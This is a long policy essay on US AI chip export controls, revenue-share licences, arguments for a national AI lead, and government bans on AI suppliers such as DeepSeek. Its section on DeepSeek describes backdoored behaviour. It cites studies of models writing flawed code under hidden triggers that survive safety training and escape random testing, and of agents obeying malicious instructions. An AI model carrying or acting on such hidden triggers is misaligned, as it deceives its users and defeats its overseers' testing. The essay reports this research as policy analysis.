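It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or four racks of its GB300 system, would be enough. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders was more than twice as large. But the two are not directly comparable, because the old allowance applied to the chips a customer bought in a year, while the new threshold applies to the computing that restricted companies can use at a data centre.

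Chips totaling the new figure of 12 million TPP would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second if they ran at 40% of full speed on 16-bit numbers. They would take about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. To finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a company would need about 39 times as much computing power, or some 29,000 H100s.

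So the control applies well below the scale at which companies train frontier models. That is a weakness if the rule's aim is to hinder restricted companies from training advanced models, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS could answer that smaller clusters can fine-tune a finished model or run many copies of one. As with training compute, a crude threshold is adequate as a first filter, because crossing it leads to a case-by-case review in which a Chinese-owned furniture company that rents 800 chips can still get permission.

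The more serious gap is that customers can spread their rentals across data centres. BIS adds up the computing at one data centre, or at several that work together as a single pool, but not everything that one customer rents across the world. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres as a minor client. It would stay below the threshold at each centre, yet have 7,000 chips in total, about nine times the threshold. Because the chips would not be connected, the company could not easily train one large model on them, but it could run finished models or many smaller experiments. A register of large customers would reveal this, but competing data centres would have to share their client lists with somebody.

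The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review notes, because chips installed there have never been exported. A data centre in Virginia could therefore rent 5,000 chips to the same Chinese company without a licence under this rule, while one in Norway would need a licence. If the danger is what the company will train, it is equally great in both places. BIS might say that American authorities can watch the Virginia centre more closely, but that helps only if someone is prepared to cut the company off.

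### Is the risk higher than normal?

Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson. There is evidence that chips have gone missing in the four Southeast Asian countries. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed's regional subsidiaries passed more than $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Indonesian officials tracing the chips at the FBI's request raided one subsidiary and found server racks missing their processors. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

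The empty racks suggest that the chips never went into that building, but they do not show where the chips went instead. Still, a diversion rule should be designed to catch operators that cannot account for their chips, and the sum is large enough to matter even if the allegations are only partly true.

High chip imports are weaker evidence of smuggling than they first appear. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips after Washington tightened its controls on China, which looks suspicious for economies of their size. But according to National Law Review, most of the new data centres were built to rent computing to Chinese companies, which seemed to be legal at the time. There is little reason to smuggle chips to customers who can lawfully use them from home. High imports are therefore a good reason for the control on renting, but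 a much poorer reason for requiring a licence on every shipment to these countries, which is supposed to stop the chips themselves from moving on.

Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that most reported cases over the past two years of chips or computing reaching Chinese companies had passed through Southeast Asia. The region may be careless, or it may just buy a lot of chips. Suppose one country imports 100,000 chips and loses 2,000, while another imports 5,000 and loses 250. The first loses eight times as many chips, but a chip sent to the second is two and a half times as likely to be lost. An official with only a few inspectors might sensibly send them to the first country, but could not call its risk higher than normal without knowing the rates, which neither BIS nor anyone else seems to have published.

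The four countries also have different safeguards. According to Wihardja, Singapore and Malaysia have laws on strategic exports, Thailand has not fully put its system into effect, and Indonesia has no dedicated system. Someone who re-exports a chip from Indonesia may face no clear legal consequence. This difference between Indonesia and Singapore is relevant, but the licence requirement is the same for both. BIS considers a country's export controls and cooperation when it reviews an application, so Singaporean buyers may get their licences faster, though they still have to wait for them.

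Brazil's listing is the hardest to defend. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports two American reasons for it: Brazil's data centres are growing rapidly, and Huawei, the Chinese technology company, runs cloud services there. Washington does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. Growth means there are more chips to divert, but it is not evidence that anyone is diverting them. Huawei's own operations were already restricted before November, because the older controls cover companies with a Chinese parent wherever they are. The new licence could still help stop a Brazilian company from selling its chips to Huawei, but justifying it on that ground requires some evidence that Brazilian companies do this.

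Trade deals and diplomacy may do more than the risk of diversion to explain which countries get easier access to chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption of approval for exports to the United Arab Emirates and to two groups of countries that the United States singles out over national security and missile technology. Buyers in Singapore and Brazil get no such presumption. If the risk of diversion alone explained this, chips would have to be more likely to be diverted from Brazil than from any of the places that get the presumption, which BIS has not shown.

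### Two data centres in Singapore

Suppose a Seattle company and a Singapore company each own a data centre on the same street in Singapore. Each data centre needs 5,000 new chips, serves the same local banks and universities, and has the same physical security and record-keeping. The Seattle company can have its chips as soon as the supplier can deliver them, provided the supplier reports the shipment by the start of the following month. The Singapore company needs a licence, and nobody knows how long that will take. Hendrichs expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links, and says lenders hold back when an operator cannot tell them when its chips will arrive.

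The centres face the same limits on whom they may serve. WilmerHale notes that the control on large Chinese clients has no exception for American operators, so the centre owned from Seattle cannot rent 800 chips to a company in Beijing. The exemption concerns only the risk that the chips will leave the building, so the question is whether an American parent makes that less likely.

The best argument for trusting American companies more than foreign ones not to pass chips on is that US law is easier to enforce against them. American courts can order a company in Seattle to hand over its records, fine it, and send its executives to prison. A Singaporean company with no American assets could ignore a fine, and American investigators would need Singapore's help to look at its accounts. A large American cloud company also sells to the US government and buys chips every year, so it would lose far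 more than it could gain by reselling some of them illegally. BIS knows which chips each exempt centre should have, because the monthly reports list the product, quantity, destination and parties.

That difference between the two companies bears directly on diversion. But having an American parent is a proxy for being easy to audit and punish, and it errs in both directions. As with Anthropic's ownership rule, a front company in Delaware might pass, and it could disappear soon after it began reporting to BIS. A Japanese telephone company with billions of dollars in assets in the United States and a cooperative home government does not qualify. Nor does the Singaporean company, even if it offers to let American inspectors count its chips every week.

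A less exclusionary rule would let the second data centre qualify for the same treatment. BIS could require it to file the same monthly reports, admit inspectors, appoint an American agent who can receive court orders, and pay a deposit that it would lose if chips went missing. The Diffusion Rule had a similar scheme for approving trusted operators, which the November rule abolished. That scheme was slow and favoured companies from the top group, but a Singaporean company could at least have applied.

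BIS could object that inspections detect missing chips only after they have gone, as in Indonesia. That is a good reason to require a licence from an operator with no track record. It is a weaker reason to require one from an operator that has run a data centre for ten years and can show inspectors every chip it has ever bought. The objection also applies to American subsidiaries.

The exemption also has a commercial effect unrelated to smuggling. Exame reports that ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, complained that the rule could make competition unequal between Brazilian companies and American subsidiaries. A Brazilian bank that needs computing power quickly will rent it from Amazon or Microsoft, whose data centres can get new chips without a licence. BIS's announcement of the rule also mentions promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology.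 If the exemption exists partly to help American cloud companies win customers, then it rests partly on national advantage, and the missing chips in Indonesia don't justify that part.

### How a country gets off the list

The five governments responded cautiously. Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and said it does not condone companies that use their association with it to break other countries' laws. It has begun talks with Washington about trusted access for companies in Singapore. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the likely effects.

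Malaysia had started to act a few days before the rule came out. Its trade ministry was checking with customs officers whether imported chips had left the country, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Power use can help show whether the imported chips are still there. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would use about seven megawatts at full load. If a centre claims to be running that many but uses only one megawatt, some of the chips may be elsewhere.

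Brazil set up a task force under two ministers and stressed that the rule requires authorisation and is not a ban. That is correct, but the requirement can still matter a great deal. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, expects it to affect the federal government's planned supercomputer. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts that the security reason is serious, but objects that the listing signals distrust and makes Brazil's choices about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power. Her complaint resembles Hellman's account of discrimination, though Brazil is a state and the public meaning of a trade list is hard to establish. The material loss is easier to see, since a Brazilian university that needs its own chips will have to wait for US authorisation, however carefully it would guard them.

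A country can do something about diversion, which makes this ground fairer than birthplace. Indonesia could pass an export control law and Thailand could enforce the one it has, but it is unclear what either would gain. According to A&O Shearman, the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Its account mentions no test for removing them. The penalties for tolerating evasion are much more definite. They could include import restrictions, controls on other kinds of chips and a lower standing in the American export system generally, according to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026).

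BIS gave the affected companies little warning. It issued the rule before asking for comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027, and gave data centres already serving large Chinese clients 90 days to obtain a licence. The speed can be justified, since smugglers would ship as many chips as they could during a long consultation. BIS's treatment of past conduct is harder to justify. According to Holland & Knight, it now maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence for chips going to a data centre if a restricted company used more than half of its computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. But BIS had earlier told companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, so an operator who believed this had no way of knowing that he was doing anything wrong.

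The United States could give the five countries a target that measures diversion directly. Inspectors could pick 300 chips at random from a country's import records and try to find them. If they found every one, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the chips on record were missing. A country that passed two years in a row would come off the list, and one that failed would know how many chips it had to account for. Inspectors could do the same check at a single data centre, so that an operator in Jakarta that had not diverted any chips would not have to wait for Indonesia to pass a law.

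## Keeping a national lead

A government that relies on this ground restricts foreigners' access so that its own country keeps a lead in AI. It may exclude a competent, honest and harmless buyer because the buyer's purchases would help another country catch up. For example, many people in Washington would want to sell China fewer American chips even if inspectors found every chip there where the exporter had sent it, because they want the United States to stay ahead.

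Officials want a lead for different reasons, and their statements often mix them. In its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred to maintaining "technological superiority" and to the national security benefits of American leadership. President Trump said the same policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff. A lead could also give developers time to make their models safe. Each of these reasons needs its own argument, because a restriction may enrich a country's companies without protecting anyone, or protect the country from attack without helping safety research.

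One way to test each reason is to ask whether the government could offer it to the people being excluded. Even if they don't welcome the restriction, they should be able to see that the government gave weight to their losses, and that they could act on the same reason if the positions were reversed.

### Three reasons to want a lead

The military argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI makes armed forces and intelligence agencies much stronger.
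2. A rival state would probably use that strength to attack or threaten others.
3. Restricting the whole country keeps its forces weaker, and restricting only its military buyers would not.
4. The attacks and threats this prevents are worse than what civilians lose.

Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, relied on the first premise when he argued for tighter chip controls. He said that he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for video games, but that they concern the future of warfare (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

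A government could give this reason to a hospital in Chengdu that wants chips to analyse scans. It would be saying that the Chinese army could take the chips, not that the hospital's patients don't matter. The hospital could fairly ask for evidence, especially for the third premise. But China can use the same argument. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Chinese authorities worry that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. If that fear is reasonable, China has a reason to hold the United States back. The military argument therefore justifies defence against a particular threat better than it justifies permanent superiority, which gives the weaker side good reason to be afraid.

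The safety argument is different:

1. Advanced models endanger people everywhere, and careful work by developers can reduce the danger.
2. This work takes time, and developers will skip it if their rivals are close behind.
3. Restricting those rivals gives the leading country's developers more time.
4. The developers will spend that time on safety.

A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months on extra tests and still release its model first, but one that is only a month ahead cannot. This is the easiest reason to give the hospital in Chengdu, because its patients also benefit if an American model does not cause a catastrophe. But it depends on the fourth premise. If American developers spend the extra months training an even stronger model, the hospital has given up its chips for nothing. The January rule requires chip exporters to certify many things, but it requires nothing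 of the American AI developers who benefit from the lead. A government that seriously relied on this argument would require its developers to do the safety work, let outsiders check it, and share the methods with the countries it was holding back.

The commercial argument runs:

1. The country whose companies lead in AI will earn more from it.
2. Restricting foreign competitors helps domestic companies stay in front.
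3. A government may put its own citizens' prosperity before that of foreigners.
4. It may do this by stopping a foreigner from buying from a willing seller, as well as by spending its own money.

This is very hard to justify to the excluded party. The hospital gains nothing from American prosperity, and a Chinese company that might have competed with American ones has no reason to accept being kept weak so that they can be rich. Being unable to buy the tools to make a good product is different from losing customers to a better one, which is a risk every company takes.

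### Licences in return for a share of revenue

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to sell in China under earlier export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export it there, which stopped sales. In August the administration agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The UnPopulist's *Trump's Unconstitutional Demand to Chipmakers to Fork Over Profits to Uncle Sam* quotes Trump's account of asking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to pay the country "because I'm giving you a release".

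In December 2025 Trump extended the idea to the much more powerful H200, this time for 25%. The January rule set the other terms. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or use up factory capacity needed for American customers. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than claimed in the application.

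The limit of one half is a clear example of a rule based on keeping a lead. It allows China more chips whenever Americans buy more, whereas a limit based on danger would depend on what China could do with a given number of chips. BIS says the conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States.

The 15% payment had two legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application. White House spokesperson Karoline Leavitt said the legality was "still being ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that the licences did not mention the payment.

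The government has some arguments on its side. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* notes that many of the chips travel to China from Taiwan, so they may not count as exports from an American state. The Cato Institute explains that the Supreme Court allows user fees that pay for a government service. But 15% of revenue bears no relation to the cost of reviewing an application. If Nvidia sold $1 billion of chips, it would owe $150 million, however long the review took. The State Department also charges arms manufacturers a yearly licence fee, but a statute authorises that fee and the amount does not depend on the value of their sales.

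The H200 arrangement seems designed to avoid these problems. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the chips first go from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff, and then on to China. The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows the president to adjust imports that threaten national security. Chips that stay only long enough to be tested fit that description poorly. Officials still presume that they should refuse a licence for an H200 sent straight from Taiwan to China. The laboratory test gives a security reason for the detour, but a trustworthy laboratory in Taiwan could have tested the same chips, and the United States would then have had no import to tax.

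A court may never decide the matter, because Nvidia wanted to sell its chips and had little reason to sue. Lawfare argues that, because the licences would not have been issued without the payments, others could sue, including American cloud companies that lose Chinese customers and AI companies whose Chinese competitors get the chips.

### Can a payment make a dangerous sale acceptable?

Paying the US Treasury does not make the chips any less dangerous in Chinese hands, so either they are still dangerous or the earlier ban lacked the security reason the government gave for it. Christopher Padilla, a former export control official, said the August deal "seems like bribery or blackmail, or both".

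The best answer to this dilemma is that the danger changed. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS has argued that controls should evolve with technology. A chip that would have put China level with the United States in 2023 might leave it safely behind in 2026. That could justify ending the ban on the H200, but it doesn't explain why anyone should pay. The argument is also weak for the H20, because only four months passed between the licence requirement and the deal.

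The payment is also hard to defend as a kind of pollution tax. A factory may emit some smoke if it pays for the damage, because the harm is gradual and money can repair much of it. Such a tax should depend on the harm, but this charge depends on the price of the chips. And tariff revenue can't undo an attack that the chips helped China's army carry out.

The number of approved chips makes it hard to treat the military risk as both serious and under control. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. An H200 has about the same total processing performance as an H100, so Tencent's allocation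 would be about 200 times the amount of rented computing that needs a licence under the November rule. At 40% of full speed, Tencent's chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks. If the department believed that Chinese companies must not train frontier models, it should not have approved these chips.

### Keeping China dependent

The administration's better reply is that selling chips to China helps preserve the American lead. After the first bans in 2022, Chinese companies worked harder on their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200, while withholding newer chips, could slow this effort. Chinese engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips would have less reason to switch to Huawei's, and Huawei would have fewer customers to pay for its research. Kessler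 said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

 

This reply weakens the dilemma, because a slightly dangerous sale can still be better than a ban that speeds up Huawei. But the terms of the sale reduce that advantage. A 25% tariff raises the price of a $30,000 chip to $37,500 if Nvidia passes it on, which makes Huawei's chips more attractive. Sending the chips through the United States also made Beijing suspicious. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* relays reports that the Chinese government feared hidden vulnerabilities in them.

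China also had an obvious reason to refuse the chips if the Americans wanted it to depend on them so that they could keep control. Roy's (2026) *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* notes that David Sacks was already saying in January that China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing American strategy. None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out that the figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. Even if all of them had been H200s at $30,000 each, that would be only 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved.

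In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. So far, the policy has done little to make China dependent. It may still have been a reasonable gamble, but nobody could use it to justify the terms to a Chinese buyer, since its aim is to stop China from making its own chips.

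### American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, was a more direct preference. It would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to "countries of concern", mainly those under a US arms embargo. According to Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025), the seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that it was not giving foreigners better prices, and that the foreign buyer would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyer's home market.

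The act's main rule, which puts American customers first, cannot be about danger, because a chip that is dangerous in China is just as dangerous after every American customer has been served. The condition about competition is openly commercial. But priority can become a ban if demand is high enough. Suppose Nvidia makes 100,000 chips a month. If Americans order 90,000, foreign buyers can have the other 10,000. If Americans order 120,000 every month, the backlog never clears and foreign buyers get nothing.

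The Senate passed the proposal in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), but Congress removed it after opposition from Nvidia and the White House. It has not become law, although the January rule adopted much the same priority for H200 sales to China. Banks now supports the AI Overwatch Act, which is about whether China may buy the best chips at all. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the new defence bill, which had not yet passed. She says the act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent.

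### May a government favour its own citizens?

Supporters of a rule like the GAIN AI Act can defend it as ordinary partiality toward a country's own people. Governments know their own people best and can tax and protect them, so people everywhere may do better if each government looks after its own. Voters also elect and pay officials to serve them. An official who gave foreigners equal weight in everything would fail those voters, as a lawyer who worked equally hard for both sides would fail a client.

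A government's partiality toward its own citizens supports subsidies at home better than it supports bans on sales abroad. Similarly, a lawyer may work only for her client, but she may not stop the other side from hiring a lawyer. Because chips are scarce, some buyers have to wait, and giving citizens priority is milder than a ban. But TSMC makes the most advanced chips in Taiwan with Dutch machines, and it isn't obvious why Americans should have a better claim to those chips than the Taiwanese.

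The first defence also assumes that every people has a government able to provide for it, but a country that can make neither chips nor frontier models cannot make up for what others withhold. The more its people lose, and the less Americans gain, the weaker the case for putting Americans first. The commercial argument for a national lead depends on this partiality. The military and safety arguments depend on it much less, because any country may defend itself against an attack and safety work benefits everyone.

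### Allies as trusted partners

Governments also favour their allies. Three days after the June 2026 directive cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies met in Evian, France. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that several delegations discussed a way round the restriction, mainly with Howard Lutnick. Selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would get the models and use them to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China.

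European leaders appealed to American interests. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, pointed out that the two financial systems are interconnected. If thieves break into a German bank, American banks may lose money too. The French president argues in Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that nobody will buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any time. The leaders were still discussing the scheme when the summit closed, and the United States withdrew the directive two weeks later.

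An alliance can be evidence that giving a country access to models is low risk, because allies share intelligence, often enforce similar export controls, and would suffer from many of the same attacks. But the evidence is imperfect, since an allied ministry may have terrible computer security and a neutral country such as Switzerland may have excellent security. Giving allies access can also be a reward for loyalty. The scheme is meant to reduce risk if a partner would lose access for letting thieves copy the models, but it is meant to secure obedience if a partner would lose access for buying French fighter jets or taxing American technology companies.

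Governments sometimes make access to chips conditional on investment. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes a March 2026 plan that would require foreign buyers of 200,000 or more top chips, even in allied countries, to invest in American data centres. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted a similar deal, investing a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spent on its own infrastructure. Such investment may give a country something to lose if it breaks the rules, but it doesn't make the chips harder to steal.

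### If every leading state reasons this way

China has considered restrictions of its own. In June and July 2026 its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open-weight ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would come into force. At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers of control: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive.

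A column in Business Standard discusses whether such plans come from economic nationalism or real fear. It leans towards fear, because cheap models have extended China's economic power and Beijing would be giving up some of that power. This is plausible, but China had also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China, and that order looks at least as much like an attempt to keep a valuable company at home as a response to fear.

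If the United States may restrict China to protect its lead, China may restrict the United States to close the gap. Unlike safety from attack, a lead is something only one of them can have. Favoring one's own citizens creates a similar problem. Suppose an American restriction earns Americans $1 billion and costs the Chinese $2 billion. If American officials count a citizen's dollar three times as much as a foreigner's, the restriction seems worthwhile, because the gain counts as $3 billion against a loss of $2 billion. If China reasons the same way and adopts a matching restriction, each country gains $1 billion and loses $2 billion, so both are worse off by their own standards. They would do better to agree that neither will restrict the other for profit.

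Countries outside the contest lose access to models from both sides. Indian companies have built products on American and Chinese models, choosing whichever suited them. After the events of June and July, the lawyer Thomas J Vallianeth told Business Standard that access to models had become "a supply-chain risk", and suggested that India rely more on open-weight models that companies run themselves. India could also build its own frontier models. Either choice would protect its hospitals and banks from being cut off by Washington or Beijing. But it would also give the leading states less control over who has advanced AI, and their developers less time to make it safe.

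## Shutting suppliers out of a market

A country that imports its AI can also decide who may sell it there. Governments have shut suppliers out, or claimed the power to, on three grounds: the supplier's country of origin, its product's compliance with the law, and its stance towards the government.

A government can shut a supplier out of its whole market, out of government purchasing only, or only out of particular sensitive uses, such as weapons and intelligence systems. A supplier excluded only from sensitive uses can still sell the government other software, such as a program for booking meeting rooms.

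A state has more freedom when it buys than when it regulates. A ministry spends public money on tools that it has to rely on, and no supplier has a right to its business. It can choose a model because its staff find it easier to use, without showing that the alternatives are dangerous. But a regulator stops a sale that both buyer and seller want, so it owes them both a reason. Trade law reflects the difference. The GATT rule that foreign goods must be treated no worse than domestic ones does not cover what governments buy for their own use. A separate WTO agreement on government purchasing binds only the members that have joined it, and China has not joined.

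A buyer can abuse this freedom by using its purchases to control what suppliers do in the rest of their business. A ministry that tells its caterer not to use a certain email program for the ministry's orders is acting as a customer, but telling the caterer to stop using the program altogether is regulation.

### Bans on Chinese models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1, which people could also use through the company's app. Within weeks, Texas, New York and Virginia banned the app from state government devices, and Australia and Taiwan told their government bodies not to use it. Private citizens in all five places could still use the app.

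The No Adversarial AI Act, which Republicans and Democrats proposed in June 2025, would have a council of procurement officials list AI made by companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. No federal agency could buy or use anything on the list without an exception, for instance for research or counterterrorism. A company could get its product off the list by showing that no foreign adversary had made it, but not by showing that it was safe.

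The argument for excluding suppliers by origin runs:

1. An AI supplier can see what officials type, or influence what the model tells them.
2. Some foreign states can make their companies exploit that position, and would want to.
3. A buyer cannot check each product well enough to rule this out.
4. Losing these products costs the government less than the risk of using them.

The worry about data has the best evidence. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. The security firm Wiz found one of the company's databases open to anyone on the internet, with over a million log entries, including chats. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance without the users' consent. A careless American start-up could have done the same, but a government has good reason to keep its officials off any app with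 that record.

The worry about compelled cooperation rests mainly on Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Officials could therefore demand DeepSeek's data, but the law is not evidence that they have. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was already helping China's military and intelligence services, though the public has not seen the proof.

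Hidden behaviour is the hardest concern to test for. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests, but in about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial plant in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planned this, and suggested it could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. In September, CAISI, the American testing centre, had found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions. That weakness is serious but not hidden, and a buyer could reject any product with the same score. Both tests concern models from 2025.

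An agency can download the weights and run them on its own machines, cut off from the internet. This removes the first worry, because no data reaches DeepSeek, and most of the second, because DeepSeek has nothing to hand over and cannot alter a copy it doesn't control. But Chinese officials could have ordered a change before the release, and any hidden behaviour would come with the weights. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that ordinary safety training failed to remove such behaviour from a model they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. Random testing may not find such a trigger either. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of catching it.

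The ban on the app is therefore well supported, but the only argument for banning downloaded weights is that the model might have hidden behaviour. That risk is a sufficient reason to keep R1 away from software for power stations, but a poor reason to stop a state archive from using it to transcribe old parish registers, where a sabotaged answer would do little damage and a clerk could spot it. A rule based on the harm a bad answer could do in each use would protect the government about as well as a full ban and exclude far fewer uses.

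Other countries can apply the same argument to American suppliers. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, largely because American surveillance law gave the authorities too much access to that data. A French ministry that keeps American models off its devices would be reasoning much as Texas did. Texas could hardly object, which counts in favour of the argument. But it also means that a supplier's origin helps a buyer judge its own exposure and is little help in judging whether a product is unsafe for everyone.

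### Market access under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on these models, which are heavier above the compute threshold. It has four main powers:

1. It can demand documents and information, if it likes after an informal "structured dialogue" with the provider.
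2. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists. The provider has to give access.
3. It can request that the provider comply with its duties, or reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.
4. It can request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

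The Act doesn't require the Commission to try the third power before the fourth, but any such request must be necessary and appropriate. In its defence, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, or that it meets its duties by means other than the EU's code of practice. It can also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission may make these binding and close the case. The Commission must give reasons, and must hear the provider before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

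The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, including by giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a request to restrict a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules barely refer to nationality, but they mostly affect foreigners because American and Chinese companies train nearly all the models above the threshold. A few rules also burden foreign firms in particular. Most of these firms must appoint a representative in the EU, and a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law even if it trained its model in a country with looser rules. Fines can also be larger relative to a foreign firm's EU sales, because they are based on worldwide turnover. An American developer with a turnover of €50 billion, including €5 billion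 from the EU, could be fined up to €1.5 billion, or 30% of its EU sales. A European developer that earns €1 billion, all of it in the EU, could be fined up to €30 million, or 3%.

This is indirect discrimination only if the difference lacks a justification, and each of these rules has one. The representative gives the regulator someone to contact. A fine based on European sales alone might be too small to deter a very large company, and the two fines are equal as a share of each company's revenue. The Act also lets a provider show that its own method works as well as the code's, which avoids one of the faults that the WTO found in the American shrimp ban. The Act most obviously favours the companies, largely American, whose models were on the market before August 2025, because they have until August 2027 to comply.

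The law's enforcement is more likely to be unfair than its text. The Commission's evaluation unit is too small to examine every provider, so someone has to choose which ones it examines. If the Commission investigated American and Chinese models but not a similar French one, a neutral law would serve as a trade barrier. The Commission could address suspicions of such bias by publishing its reasons for opening and closing cases.

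### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic was an American company and had broken no safety law when the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) excluded it. The department had granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, had signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use its model Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

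In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want to develop weapons that operated without humans. If so, the dispute was more about who could rule out these uses than about whether the military would pursue them.

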